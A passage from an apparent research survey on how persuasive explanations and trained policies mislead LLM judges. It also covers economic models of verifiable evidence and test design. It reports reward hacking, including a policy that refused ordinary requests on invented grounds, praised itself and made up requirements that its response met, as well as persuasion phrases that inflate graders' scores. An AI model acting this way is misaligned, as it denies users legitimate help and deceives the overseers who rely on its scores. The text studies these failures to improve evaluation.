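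The judges also relied at least partly on the images, so the supporting text competed with visual evidence. When Cai and colleagues replaced the images with blank ones for 11 judges, d′ fell in 40 of the 44 combinations of judge and explanation type.

Two judges did not become more lenient. Gemini 3.1 Pro's criterion rose by 0.11 or 0.12 with every kind of supporting explanation and with empty text, so the content seems to have made little difference. GPT-5.6 Luna's criterion also rose slightly, and its discriminability improved by 0.22 to 0.50. It improved by 0.29 even with empty text, so the arguments may not be the reason.

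Luna looks less exceptional in a second test, which used 120 questions about everyday scenes, each with one right and one wrong answer, and explanations from Grok 4.6. With plain justifications, the share of wrong answers that Luna rejected fell from 75.0% to 70.8%, a difference of five answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro's share fell from 92.5% to 90.8%, a difference of two. The average fall across the 12 judges was 15.5 points. Drawing a red box around the object named in the answer lowered rejection by another 7.2 points. The box showed only where the object was and gave no evidence that the answer was right.

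Cai and colleagues ran the commercial judges at their lowest reasoning settings, so these results may not hold for the same models when they reason at length. In a check on six open models, supporting explanations raised the average rating of wrong answers by about 14 points on a 100-point scale in the standard set-up, and still raised it by 10 to 12 points when the judge was asked to reason before its verdict. When the answer and explanation formed one continuous response, the rise was 20 to 23 points, so the main results may understate the effect for judges that score whole responses.

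### Instructions that move the bar back

Cai and colleagues gave ten judges persuasive explanations and tried five one-sentence additions to the judges' instructions. The judges rejected 40.2% of wrong answers without explanations and 24.4% with them. An instruction to be conservative raised the second rate to 30.4%, and an instruction to work out the answer first raised it to 27.5%. Warnings that the explanation might be biasing or persuasive raised it by less than one point, and asking for a summary of the explanation did not raise it.

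The conservative instruction worked best on Gemma 3 12B, whose rejection of wrong answers rose from 25.8% to 48.5%, but its rejection of right answers also rose, from 9.8% to 24.8%. These figures give a d′ of 0.64 both before and after, so the instruction only moved the cut-off. The same instruction slightly lowered the rejection of wrong answers by InternVL3.5 8B, another open model, so a developer would have to test it on each judge.

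### Why the shift does not prove an updating error

A Bayesian judge may also accept more answers after hearing the case for them. The courtroom judge convicted more often after the prosecutor's best test, even though she updated correctly. Bayes plausibility requires her average belief after the test to equal her prior, but it doesn't fix how often her belief reaches the threshold for conviction. A change in acceptance rates therefore cannot show that a judge updated incorrectly.

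Some of the evidence does point towards such a failure. GPT-5.4 mini wrote a supporting explanation for every answer, right or wrong. A Bayesian who knew this would learn only from an explanation's content, not from its existence. If the content was informative enough to change her verdicts, we would expect her to get better at separating right answers from wrong ones. But average discriminability did not clearly improve. In the six open models from the reasoning check, plain justifications also raised average ratings by about 14 points for wrong answers and 15 for right ones. Such a predictable rise would fail the martingale test if the ratings were probabilities, but they are only four ordered labels, and the steps between them need not be equal.

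The judges also lacked information about how the sender chose his messages. If well-explained answers were usually right in their training data, their assumptions about the sender may have been outdated, like those of the model trained on the investigators' reports. The condition without explanations doesn't measure a judge's prior either, because an answer without an explanation is still a message. A judge that usually receives answers with explanations might reasonably rate an answer without one as less likely to be right.

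In a stricter test, experimenters would tell the judges that the sender supports every answer he gives, ask them for probabilities, and check whether explanations still raise the average probability.

### Persuasive phrases in wrong solutions

The effect of an appeal is easier to interpret when the appeal contains no argument about the problem, since it then gives a judge almost no reason to change its score. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) added such appeals to mathematical solutions in *Can You Trick the Grader?*. They took questions from six sets of mathematics problems and had GPT-4o write solutions with deliberate errors, which people then checked. Fourteen language models scored the solutions from 0 to 5, with and without phrases based on seven persuasion techniques, including flattery, appeals to pity and claims that an expert had approved the solution.

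Hwang and colleagues reported detailed results for four judges. Scores rose in 117 of the 168 combinations of judge, technique and problem set. One of the most reliable techniques was to suggest that the judge had approved similar reasoning before, which raised the score in 22 of 24 cases, by an average of 3.55% in those 22. The largest rise from a single technique was 8%, when GPT-3.5 Turbo's average score on one problem set went from 3.88 to 4.19.

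These figures make the judges look somewhat more vulnerable than they were. Hwang and colleagues counted any rise in score as a success and averaged the effect over successes only. If the phrases had no effect, random variation would still make about half of the changes positive. GPT-4o gave higher scores in only 14 of the 42 combinations, and its scores fell by about 0.7% on average across all 42. It gave lower scores on all six problem sets when the phrase claimed that most people agreed with the solution.

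A sender, however, would use only the techniques that work. Appeals to past approval and to the effort behind the solution each raised GPT-4o's scores by 1.6% to 1.7% on average. Combining two techniques had a larger effect. For Qwen2.5 14B, the strongest pair raised scores by 5.8% to 10.6%, depending on the problem set.

Larger models were not consistently more resistant to persuasion; Llama 3.1 70B, for example, raised its scores more often than the 8B version. Telling the judge to ignore persuasion reduced the effect of some techniques but not others. Asking it to reason step by step tended to increase persuasion's effect, because the judge often used the persuasive phrases in its own justification.

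The judges were lenient even without persuasive phrases. GPT-4o gave the wrong solutions average scores between 2.58 and 3.29, depending on the problem set, though partly correct solutions may deserve some credit. The phrases added little to these scores. Every solution was wrong, so the experiment didn't test whether the phrases would raise the scores of correct solutions equally.

### From average messages to selected ones

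Neither study's researchers selected messages by testing them on the judge. For each JUPE question, Cai and colleagues used 82 persuasive explanations, two for each technique, and reported the average effect. A sender who could query the judge would submit the most effective explanation.

Suppose one in ten explanations for a particular wrong answer gets a judge to accept it. If the judge's decisions on different explanations are independent, a sender who tests ten has a 65% chance of finding at least one that works. Real explanations for the same answer resemble each other, so the sender would probably gain less from testing ten.

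Averages across judges can also understate what a sender gains. In JUPE, the persuasion techniques that worked best varied considerably from judge to judge. A technique that works on most judges may do no better than a plain justification on the one a sender faces, so he may do much better by testing his messages on that judge.

### A sender trained against the judge

Reinforcement learning makes this kind of search systematic, with the model in training, called the policy, as the sender. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studies how reliable different judges remain when a policy is trained to score well with them. It covers tasks such as creative writing, where no program can check whether a response is good.

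They followed a design that Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton had used in 2022. One model serves as the gold standard and labels the data for training a second judge. The policy learns only from the second judge's scores, while the experimenter tracks the scores from both. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found the usual pattern of reward hacking. As training went on, the policy's scores from the second judge kept rising, but its scores from the gold standard eventually fell.

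Liu and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model that reasons before it answers, as their own gold standard. It scored responses from 0 to 9 for how well they followed the user's instructions and for qualities such as accuracy and helpfulness. Liu and colleagues trained smaller judges, versions of Qwen3 with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, on about 164,000 of these labelled examples.

Half of the comparison concerned judges that predict the score directly. The other judges write out their reasoning first. Liu and colleagues trained them to imitate the gold standard's reasoning as well as its scores, and then used reinforcement learning with the reward

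1 − (ŝ − s)² / 81,

where s is the gold standard's score and ŝ the judge's. An exact match earns 1 and an error of three points earns 0.89. If the judge gives no valid score, it gets −1.

Liu and colleagues then froze each judge and trained three small language models against it for up to 1,200 steps, with at least a thousand scored responses per step. The training signal was the average of the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gave to each, which is finer than a whole-number score.

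Every policy trained under a judge without reasoning ended in severe reward hacking. Most of them reached the maximum score of 9 from their own judge while their gold-standard scores fell. Neither a larger judge nor a penalty for moving too far from the original model prevented the fall, though the larger judge delayed it and allowed a higher peak.

Both scores rose under the reasoning judges. The gold-standard score rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps, then much faster. From these curves alone, the reasoning judges appear to have solved the problem.

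### What the high scores were for

Liu and colleagues then read 100 responses from the Llama 3.1 8B policy trained under the 4B reasoning judge. In all of them, the policy refused an ordinary request on invented grounds and added text that presented the refusal as the correct response. The policy had found messages that the gold standard scored highly, although they were useless to the user.

The gold standard's instructions already had rules against manipulative responses, because Liu and colleagues had seen some in earlier experiments. They then rewrote the instructions several times to target the new pattern, but the gold standard still missed it.

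The approach also worked on a judge not used in training. In Arena-Hard, a public benchmark, GPT-4.1 compares a model's responses with those of a baseline model. The policy scored 89.6% on creative writing, above Gemini 2.5 at 85.2% and below OpenAI's o3 at 92.4%. On the benchmark's harder prompts it scored 39.1%. The policies trained from the other two base models scored lower on this benchmark. GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b are both OpenAI models, so they may share weaknesses that other judges lack.

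Judges that compare two responses were just as vulnerable. Liu and colleagues trained another Llama policy with a reasoning judge that compared responses, and the policy scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the harder prompts. It too learned to produce adversarial responses, for example by praising itself and inventing requirements that its response met. GPT-4.1 tended to accept these requirements as the user's own. This experiment was smaller because comparisons made training take about six times as long.

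### Agreement on ordinary responses

Liu and colleagues also used Krippendorff's alpha to measure how closely each judge agreed with the gold standard on ordinary responses. On their scale, 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

| Judge | Agreement | Policies' final scores from the gold standard |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Low |
| 14B, no reasoning, with a marking guide for each request | 89.7 | Low |
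| 4B, imitates the gold standard's reasoning | 85.9 | High |
| 8B, imitates the gold standard's reasoning | 89.3 | High |
| 8B, reasons but learned only from scores | 86.0 | Low |

A judge's agreement with the gold standard did not predict how policies trained against it would turn out. The 8B judge that learned only from scores agreed with the gold standard as closely as the 4B judge that imitated the gold standard's reasoning, but the policies trained against them had opposite outcomes. Policies trained against the judge with the highest agreement in the table failed. A developer who chose a judge by its accuracy on a fixed set of responses would therefore know little about how it would perform against a trained sender.

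Liu and colleagues also trained 8B judges on shorter reasoning from the gold standard, averaging 43 and 200 tokens instead of 982. Policies trained under the 43-token judge showed more reward hacking. The 200-token judge gave better results, but they were still worse than those from the 982-token judge.

Liu and colleagues conclude that a judge needs access to the gold standard's reasoning to produce policies that the gold standard scores highly. One possible reason is that a judge trained to imitate this reasoning also learns to make the gold standard's mistakes. A policy that exploits the judge would then exploit the gold standard too, just as what a sender learns from a surrogate carries over to a receiver that makes the same errors. A judge trained without the reasoning would make more mistakes of its own, and the gold standard could detect when a policy exploits those. The experiment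 did not test this explanation directly.

Low gold-standard scores can therefore reveal reward hacking, but high scores cannot rule it out.

### Training persuaders in a Bayesian framework

Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, trained senders to change a model's opinion. The receiver rates its position on a controversial claim from 1 ("strongly oppose") to 7 ("strongly support"), reads the sender's message and then rates its position again. The sender's reward is the increase in the rating. Conversations have either one round or three. The claims come from existing collections of human arguments, such as online debates.

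Cheng and You describe the task using Bayesian persuasion theory. In the experiment, though, the receiver takes only the messages as input and its parameters stay fixed while the sender learns, so the sender faces a fixed function.

The sender, Llama 3.2 3B, was trained with two standard reinforcement learning algorithms against Llama 3.1 8B as the receiver. It was also tested on two receivers that were not used in training. The table shows the average gain in points for one of the algorithms, and the other gave similar results.

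| Receiver | One round, before training | One round, after | Three rounds, before | Three rounds, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (used in training) | −0.01 | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.21 | 1.45 | 1.34 | 1.67 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.86 |

Training the sender increased the gains, and the improvement carried over to the new receivers. Cheng and You take this as a sign that the sender learned more than how to exploit one model, but shared weaknesses in the receivers could also explain it. The choice of receiver mattered more than the training, since an untrained sender moved Mistral much further than a trained one moved Llama.

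DeepSeek R1, a much larger model, moved Llama by 0.23 points in one round and 1.27 in three without any training for the task.

We can compare these gains with the limit for a Bayesian receiver who reports the whole number nearest to her average estimate of the right position. Her report is always within 0.5 of that estimate, and her estimates average to her starting estimate, so her average report stays within 0.5 of her starting estimate. The sender can therefore raise her average report by at most 1 point, from 0.5 below her starting estimate to 0.5 above it. Mistral's average gains exceeded this limit in every condition, and so did Llama's after three rounds with DeepSeek R1.

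These receivers therefore did not behave like Bayesians of this kind who knew the sender's scheme. The limit does not apply to a Bayesian who reports whichever position she thinks most likely, because a small change in belief can move her report by several points. Controversial claims have no agreed correct position, so the experiment cannot show whether the receivers' opinions became more or less accurate. Cheng and You acknowledge that language models are not fully rational receivers and may make incoherent judgments.

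### A protocol for measuring the damage

To measure a judge's vulnerability, a tester needs answers whose correctness is known independently of the judge. In mathematics and programming, a program can often check them. In other fields, the tester can use reference answers that the judge does not see. The set should contain enough right and wrong answers to measure the judge on each group separately. With 96 wrong answers, as in JUPE, one judge's rejection rate has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. About 600 wrong answers would reduce it to 2 points.

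The baseline is the judge's verdicts on these answers without explanations. The tester then adds ordinary justifications and keeps the answers fixed, so any change in verdict must come from the added text. Empty text and explanations from other questions serve as controls. If the judge samples its output, each case needs several runs.

The tester should report acceptance rates separately for right and wrong answers and calculate d′ and c from them. If the judge can give probabilities, the tester should also report the calibration gap for each group of messages.

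Next, the sender can submit the justification the judge scores highest out of 10 for each answer, then out of 100, then out of 1,000. After that, the tester can train a policy against the judge. For part of this work, the answers should stay fixed while only the justifications change. The share of right answers then stays the same, so any increase in the acceptance of wrong answers is a loss. In a separate run, the policy should also be able to change its answers, as in ordinary training. The tester must then check the new answers, because some of the increase in score may come from better answers.

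A second judge should score the results without guiding the search. It should have as little as possible in common with the first judge, including its training labels, its reasoning traces and the company that built it. A second language model is not enough, though, because GPT-4.1 was misled by policies it had no role in training. People should also read a random sample of the responses. If 3% of the responses use a manipulative approach, a sample of 100 has about a 95% chance of containing at least one example.

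A single graph should plot the first judge's scores, the second judge's scores and the true quality of the answers against the number of scored attempts.

| What happens as effort increases | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The judge accepts more right answers and fewer wrong ones | The messages help the judge |
| The judge accepts more of both, and d′ stays about the same | The judge has become more lenient |
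| The first judge's scores rise and the second judge's fall | The sender exploits errors that only the first judge makes |
| Both judges' scores rise and true quality does not | The sender exploits errors that the judges share |

The search should go at least as far as a real sender could. The gold-standard scores of Liu and colleagues' policies rose sharply after 700 to 1,000 steps, so a test that stopped at 500 would have missed the rise. If the judge will supply rewards in training, the test needs to be as long as the planned training run. The tester should also repeat the test if a protective method changes the judge, because the sender can then search for messages that work on the new version.

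## Choosing the receiver's rule before the sender moves

A frozen judge responds the same way when the sender changes strategy, which is how the prosecutor exploited the stale model. But a fixed response is also a commitment, and commitment can help the side that makes it. A receiver who picks her rule before the sender moves does at least as well as one who decides afterwards, provided she can predict how the sender will react, because she can pick the rule she would have followed anyway.

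No rule can help the receiver if the sender can send any message in any state without a direct loss of payoff, because she then learns nothing from the sender's choice. The rules in this section work because the sender sometimes cannot send a false message, has trouble thinking of one, or loses payoff by sending it.

### One fact out of two

Glazer and Rubinstein (2004), in *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, give the example of an employer who has time to check only one of an applicant's two previous jobs. Let x₁ and x₂ be the applicant's performance in each job, independent and equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The employer wants to hire the applicant if x₁ + x₂ is at least 1. The applicant wants the job whatever the values of x₁ and x₂.

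In the 2004 paper, the employer hears the applicant's claim and then decides which job to check. *A study in the pragmatics of persuasion* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2006) lets the sender choose which fact to show. He cannot forge it, but he can hide the other fact.

Suppose the employer accepts any applicant who shows a score of at least t, where t is 1/2 or more. We can draw the applicants as points in a square, with one score on each axis. She wrongly accepts those with one score of at least t and a sum below 1. They fill two right-angled triangles with equal sides of 1 − t, so their total area is (1 − t)². She wrongly rejects those with both scores below t and a sum of at least 1, who fill one triangle with equal sides of 2t − 1. Her probability of error is therefore

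(1 − t)² + ½(2t − 1)².

The expression equals 1/4 + 0 = 1/4 at t = 1/2 and 1/9 + 1/18 = 1/6 at t = 2/3. Its slope, 6t − 4, is zero at t = 2/3, so no other threshold does better.

Both papers report an error of 1/6 for thresholds of 2/3. Both also mention an error of 1/4, but for different receivers. In the 2006 paper, the receiver uses a threshold of 1/2 when the sender chooses what to show, and every mistake is a wrong acceptance. In the 2004 paper, the receiver ignores the sender and always checks the same job, also with a threshold of 1/2, and half of her mistakes are wrong rejections.

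A learned judge could move from one case to the other without anyone noticing. Suppose each of its training files contained one of an applicant's two scores, picked at random by a clerk. When the file shows a score of t, the two scores sum to at least 1 with probability t, so the model learns to accept scores of 1/2 or higher. Once applicants choose which score to show, the model accepts 75% of them instead of 50%, but it still errs in a quarter of cases, so a developer who monitored only its accuracy would see no change.

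Glazer and Rubinstein also prove that no rule can err less than 1/6 of the time. For example, suppose a good applicant has scores of 0.6 and 0.6, one bad applicant has 0.6 and 0.27, and another has 0.27 and 0.6. Whichever score the good applicant shows, one of the bad applicants can show the same one. The employer must therefore reject the good applicant or accept at least one of the bad ones, so she makes at least one mistake among the three. Glazer and Rubinstein call this the L-principle, after the shape the three points form in the square. They then find enough separate triples like this that the good applicants in them make up 1/6 of the population.

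Randomizing can help the receiver when she checks the facts herself, but not when the sender chooses the evidence. In an example from Glazer and Rubinstein, each of three facts is equally likely to be good or bad, and the receiver wants to accept if at least two are good. If she asks the sender to name two good facts and checks one of them at random, she errs in 3/16 of cases. The best rule that doesn't randomize errs in 1/4.

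To design these rules, the receiver has to know how the facts are distributed and how many of them the sender can show. She doesn't have to estimate how much the sender would lose by lying, because he cannot fake the fact she sees.

### Rules the receiver would keep anyway

An employer who had made no commitment, but knew that applicants show their better score, would also choose a threshold of 2/3, as would a judge retrained on the scores that applicants choose to show. If the better score is t, the other is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to t, so the chance that they sum to at least 1 is (2t − 1)/t. This is 1/3 when t is 0.6 and 1/2 when t is 2/3.

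Glazer and Rubinstein prove that every optimal rule is credible if there are finitely many states and the receiver can only accept or reject. A rule is credible if, in some equilibrium, the receiver follows it without being bound to.

Training may not produce a rule even if the rule is credible. Suppose each of five facts independently supports the sender's case with probability 1/2, giving 32 equally likely states. The receiver wants to accept if at least three facts support the case, but the sender can show only two. If the receiver accepts any two supporting facts, she wrongly accepts in the 10 states that have exactly two. Glazer and Rubinstein find a better rule, in which the receiver divides the facts into a group of three and a group of two and accepts only if both supporting facts shown are from the same group. A sender with at least three supporting facts always has two in the same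 group, so the receiver never rejects a good case. She wrongly accepts only in the 4 states where exactly two facts support the case and both are in the same group.

If senders with a choice of pairs pick one at random, a judge trained on their submissions will not learn the groups. Senders can show a pair in 26 states, 16 of which are good, and every pair is equally strong evidence of a good state, so the judge learns to accept any pair. Once senders face the grouped rule, only those with nothing better still show a mixed pair. All their cases are bad, and a judge trained on these submissions therefore learns the grouped rule. Retraining would keep either rule in place, so the designer has to choose the grouped one deliberately.

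When the receiver has more than two actions, she may have to follow a rule she would like to break. We can restate Glazer and Rubinstein's example as a funder deciding on grants. Forty percent of applicants deserve a full grant and have no documents. The other 60% deserve half a grant and hold a document that proves it, which they can withhold. The funder gains 1 for giving the right grant, loses 1 for giving the wrong one, and gets 0 for giving nothing.

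If she commits to a rule that doesn't use chance, she can earn at most 0.6. She does this by giving half a grant to anyone with the document and nothing to anyone without it. The applicants without it are then exactly those who deserve full grants, so she would like to pay them, but if the others expected that, they would leave out their documents too. Without commitment, she earns only 0.2. A frozen judge could keep to the 0.6 rule, whereas a judge retrained on the resulting submissions would learn to give full grants to applicants without documents.

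Burdea, Montero and Sefton (2020), in *Communication with Partially Verifiable Information*, had people play both versions of the two-fact game without commitment. Each fact had a value from 1 to 9, and accepting was right if the values summed to at least 11. The best rule is to accept when the receiver sees a 7 or more, which errs in 15 of the 81 combinations. Senders who controlled the evidence usually revealed the higher value and exaggerated the other. Receivers' responses were sensible overall but erratic, and they earned less than they would in theory have earned with the best rule. They earned about the same whether they or the senders chose which fact to reveal.

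Burdea and colleagues then worked out which strategy would have earned the most against the senders they had observed. In both versions, that strategy was one of the optimal commitment rules, and it took account of what senders claimed, since some senders admitted that their case was bad.

### When commitment makes no difference

In the two-fact game, the sender can never show everything he knows. *Evidence Games* (Hart, Kremer and Perry, 2017) studies senders who can show everything they know, and gives conditions under which a receiver who commits to a rule in advance gets the same outcome as one who chooses a response after seeing the evidence.

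In the working-paper version, Hart, Kremer and Perry (2015) give the example of a professor who negotiates his salary with a dean. The dean wants to pay the professor as close to his value as possible, and the professor wants as much as he can get. Half of all professors have no evidence and are worth 60. A quarter have good news and are worth 90, and a quarter have bad news and are worth 30.

Without commitment, professors with good news show it and get 90, while those with bad news hide it. Unraveling is therefore incomplete, and the dean pays (0.5 × 60 + 0.25 × 30) / 0.75 = 50 to everyone who shows nothing. If she could commit and wanted to draw out the bad news, she would have to pay professors who reveal it at least as much as those who show nothing, even though the professors with bad news are worth less. Moving these two salaries closer together always reduces her error, so the best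 policy she can commit to is also to pay 90 for good news and 50 to everyone else.

Their theorem extends this to any set of types that meets four conditions:

- The sender can hide evidence but not forge it, and he can always show all of it. If he can pass for someone with less evidence, he can also pass for anyone that person could pass for.
- Every sender prefers a higher reward, whatever he knows.
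- For any belief the receiver might hold, her expected payoff rises smoothly up to a single best reward and then falls.
- The sender shows everything if he would gain nothing by hiding it, and the receiver takes evidence that she did not expect to see at face value. Hart and colleagues call this truth-leaning.

A judge can find the dean's policy through retraining. Suppose it first learned from professors who disclosed everything, so it pays 60 for silence. Professors with bad news then start hiding it, the average value of those who stay silent falls to 50, and the retrained judge pays 50. Professors with bad news still prefer 50 to the 30 they would get by disclosing it, so nothing changes after that. The designer needs to know only the average value of those who submit the same evidence, not the professors' costs or methods.

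Hart and colleagues show with counterexamples that each of the conditions is necessary. For instance, commitment can help when the sender's preferences depend on what he knows. Suppose half of professors have no evidence, are worth 60 and want the highest salary possible. The rest have bad news, are worth 30 and want a salary as close to 50 as possible, because a higher one would bring unwelcome duties. Without commitment, the dean pays everyone 45, and her average squared error is 225. If she commits to paying 30 for bad news and 70 for silence, professors with bad news are willing to reveal it, and her average squared error falls to 50. Without commitment, she would not pay 70 for silence, because she would know that the silent professors are worth only 60.

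The result also fails if some senders cannot show all their evidence, for instance because justifications have a maximum length. Suppose there are three equally common types, worth 0, 1 and 3. The first two can show only their own evidence, and the type worth 3 must imitate one or the other. If it imitates the type worth 1, the receiver scores both of them 2, and her average squared error is 0.67. No rule she could commit to would do better. But in another equilibrium, the type worth 3 imitates the type worth 0, and her average squared error is 1.5. A judge trained on data from that equilibrium would score the evidence of the type worth 0 at 1.5 and the evidence of the type worth 1 at only 1, so the type worth 3 would keep imitating the type worth 0.

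A learned judge may also violate the last condition. Hart and colleagues describe an equilibrium in which no professor shows any evidence, because the dean would hold even good news against him. She believes that anyone who showed such news would probably be hiding bad news as well, and since no professor shows any, she has no chance to correct this belief. The equilibrium is ruled out if the dean takes unexpected evidence at face value. But a learned judge's score for evidence that was absent from its training data depends on how it generalises, so developers would have to add examples of such evidence to the data.

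### Judges that only accept or reject

The dean can pay any amount, but many judges can choose from only a few verdicts. Jiang (2020), in *Equilibrium Refinement in Finite Evidence Games*, shows that a truth-leaning equilibrium may not exist in that case. In his example, a regulator gains 1 from approving a good aircraft design and loses 2 from approving a bad one, so she approves a design if it has more than a 2/3 chance of being good. Half of the designs are good. The manufacturer has evidence of faults in two thirds of the bad ones.

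If the manufacturer revealed all this evidence, a design shown without evidence would be good with probability 3/4. The regulator would approve it, so he would gain by hiding the faults. If he hid them all, the probability would be 1/2 and she would reject every design. Hiding would then gain him nothing, so a truth-leaning manufacturer would reveal the faults. In every equilibrium, the regulator rejects all designs and the manufacturer hides his evidence at least a quarter of the time.

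Commitment would not help this regulator. If she sometimes approved designs submitted without evidence, she would approve those with hidden faults just as often, and the harm from them would outweigh the benefit from the good ones. To make the manufacturer reveal the faults, she would have to approve designs she knew were bad at least as often as those submitted without evidence. Her best rule is therefore to reject everything, and it is credible, as Glazer and Rubinstein's theorem implies. Retraining may not settle on this rule, though, because a judge that learned from each round of a truth-leaning manufacturer's submissions could switch back and forth between approving and rejecting designs submitted without evidence.

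Jiang restores an equilibrium by adding a little randomness to the regulator's payoff from approval. A design without evidence then always has a small chance of approval, so the manufacturer hides every fault. Senders have the same reason to hide bad news from a judge that samples its verdicts, even if it rejects most cases submitted without evidence.

### Conditions that only some senders can work out how to meet

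Sometimes the receiver cannot check any of the sender's answers. In *A Model of Persuasion with Boundedly Rational Agents*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2012) suppose that the receiver publishes a list of conditions, called a codex, and accepts anyone whose answers satisfy all of them. The sender is free to lie, but the rule can still separate good cases from bad ones if senders are limited in their ability to invent the right answers.

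In one example, a committee wants candidates with consistent preferences. It asks each candidate to compare three plans, a, b and c, two at a time. Of the eight possible sets of answers, six rank the plans in order and two form a cycle, such as preferring a to b, b to c and c to a.

The obvious codex, which accepts all six rankings, lets a candidate with cyclical preferences pass by reversing one answer. He can tell which answer to reverse from its condition that anyone who prefers a to b and b to c must also prefer a to c. Glazer and Rubinstein's codex keeps that condition and its mirror image, that anyone who prefers c to b and b to a must also prefer c to a. It adds that a candidate who puts a above both other plans must put c above b, and that one who puts c above both must put a above b. Only the four rankings in which b is not in the middle satisfy all four conditions.

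Bob's true ranking is a, b, c. He breaks the condition that requires c above b, so he reverses that answer, submits a, c, b and passes. Carol's preferences form a cycle. The only condition she breaks requires a above c, and reversing that answer gives her the ranking a, b, c, which fails because b is in the middle. Everyone with a consistent ranking can therefore pass, although some have to lie, and nobody with a cycle can.

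A judge trained on truthful answers would learn the obvious rule, because all six rankings come from candidates the committee wants. Carol would pass under that rule by changing one answer. The better codex has to reject two kinds of honest answer to lead her to a lie that fails, and a designer can find it only by knowing how candidates search for a lie. In the model, they start from the truth, change only the answers that a violated condition requires them to change, and do this only once. If Carol repeated the procedure from the ranking a, b, c, she would make the same change as Bob and pass.

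Very little of this protection remains when the sender can search by machine. Glazer and Rubinstein acknowledge that a fully rational sender can satisfy the codex whatever the truth is. A program could immediately try all eight sets of answers. With 20 yes-or-no questions there are about a million sets, which a program can still search easily, and because the conditions are public, it can often work out a passing set without trying them all. Every sender then passes, so the verdict carries no information. Keeping the conditions secret would not restore the model, because candidates like Bob need to read them to pass, and a sender with query access could discover much of the list anyway.

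Conditions can still be useful if meeting them is what the receiver wants. A proof that satisfies a sound proof checker is correct, no matter how long a machine searched for it or for what purpose. A set of tests for a computer program comes close, but a faulty program may pass every test. The committee's questions are at the other extreme, because they concern facts about the candidate that the answers can't change.

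### A stricter pass mark

If false claims cost the sender something, the receiver can design a test that takes that cost into account. *Test Design under Falsification* (Perez-Richet and Skreta, 2022) uses the example of vehicle emissions, where some manufacturers have installed devices that lower emissions only during tests. Let s be the margin by which a vehicle meets the legal limit, so that it complies if s is at least 0. The regulator gains s from approving the vehicle, which is a loss if s is negative. The manufacturer gains 1 from approval and can pay to make the vehicle appear to have a different margin.

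The numbers from one of the paper's figures illustrate how the best test works. The margin is equally likely to be anywhere from −3 to 2, and raising its apparent value by d lowers the sender's payoff by γd / (1 + d), where a higher γ means a larger loss from falsifying.

Suppose γ is 2 and the regulator approves any vehicle whose apparent margin is at least 0. Raising the apparent margin by 1 costs 1, so every manufacturer whose true margin is between −1 and 0 falsifies and gets approval. If the regulator moves the pass mark to 1, these manufacturers are too far from it for falsifying to be worth the cost. Manufacturers with true margins between 0 and 1 are close enough that they pay to reach it. She then approves every compliant vehicle and no others. Perez-Richet and Skreta call this productive falsification and show that optimal tests have to rely on it.

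When γ is 1.3, even the highest possible pass mark, 2, is too low to deter all falsification. A manufacturer just below the legal limit can reach it at a cost of 0.87, for a net gain of 0.13. The best test therefore approves him 13% of the time if he does not falsify, which is just enough to make him indifferent between being honest and falsifying to guarantee approval. This chance falls as the true margin gets worse, and reaches zero at −1.33.

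When γ is 1, this method would give even the worst vehicles some chance of approval. The regulator does better by approving only 80% of those that reach the mark, which makes falsifying less attractive to everyone. The table compares her average payoff from the best test with that from a fixed rule that approves every vehicle with an apparent margin of 0 or more. With perfect information, she would get 0.40.

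| Cost scale γ | Best pass mark | Approval if compliant | Approval if just below the limit | Payoff, best test | Payoff, fixed pass mark of 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 100% | 0% | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 1.3 | 2 | 100% | 13% | 0.39 | −0.50 |
| 1 | 2 | 80% | 13% | 0.31 | −0.50 |

The fixed rule does so badly in the last two rows because every manufacturer falsifies and gets approval. The regulator would do better to reject everything and get 0.

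A judge trained on genuine margins would learn the pass mark of 0. Retraining would help, but it would stop raising the mark too early. Suppose γ = 2 and the judge raises its mark whenever the vehicles that appear to be exactly at the mark have a negative average true margin. With a mark of 0.5, manufacturers with true margins from −0.5 to 0.5 all falsify to reach it. Their average true margin is 0, so the judge has no reason to raise the mark further. The regulator's payoff there is 0.375, and she would have to raise the mark to 1 without any evidence from current submissions that 0.5 was too low.

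For this calculation, she also needs to know the distribution of the manufacturers' true margins and the cost of every possible falsification. The theorem assumes that everyone faces the same costs, and that one large falsification never costs more than two smaller ones that add up to it. However, the designer only has to commit to the test. Perez-Richet and Skreta prove that she would gain nothing by also committing to the final decision, since the receiver is willing to follow the test's recommendations.

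If falsifying is free, as it is by default for a model in training, every test of this kind is uninformative. Perez-Richet and Skreta find that the receiver can then learn something only if she can detect how much the sender falsifies. Her test can use several grades instead of two verdicts, and each grade becomes weaker evidence as falsification increases, so the sender lowers the value of his own results by falsifying. To detect falsification, the receiver has to observe the sender's strategy as well as his message, as the Bayesian judge does in the courtroom example.

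### Giving manipulable data less weight

Perez-Richet and Skreta's regulator knows how hard it is to cheat. But often some senders are much better at cheating than others, and the receiver cannot tell which. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) shows that the receiver should then give the data less weight than they seem to justify.

Let q be the quality that the receiver wants to estimate, and let her estimate be w times the observed data x, plus a constant. Senders want high estimates, so they inflate their data more when the weight w is higher:

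x = q + w·g.

Here g is a sender's ability or willingness to game the rule. If g were the same for everyone, the constant could cancel the inflation completely. But g varies between senders, so a high x may reflect high quality or skilful gaming.

Suppose q and g are independent and each has a variance of 1. Once the constant has removed the average error, the mean squared error is

(1 − w)² + w⁴.

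The first term is what the receiver loses by responding too little to quality, and the second is the noise from gaming. Before anyone games the rule, x equals q, so a naive designer sets w to 1. Once the senders game this rule, her error becomes 1, which is no better than ignoring the data.

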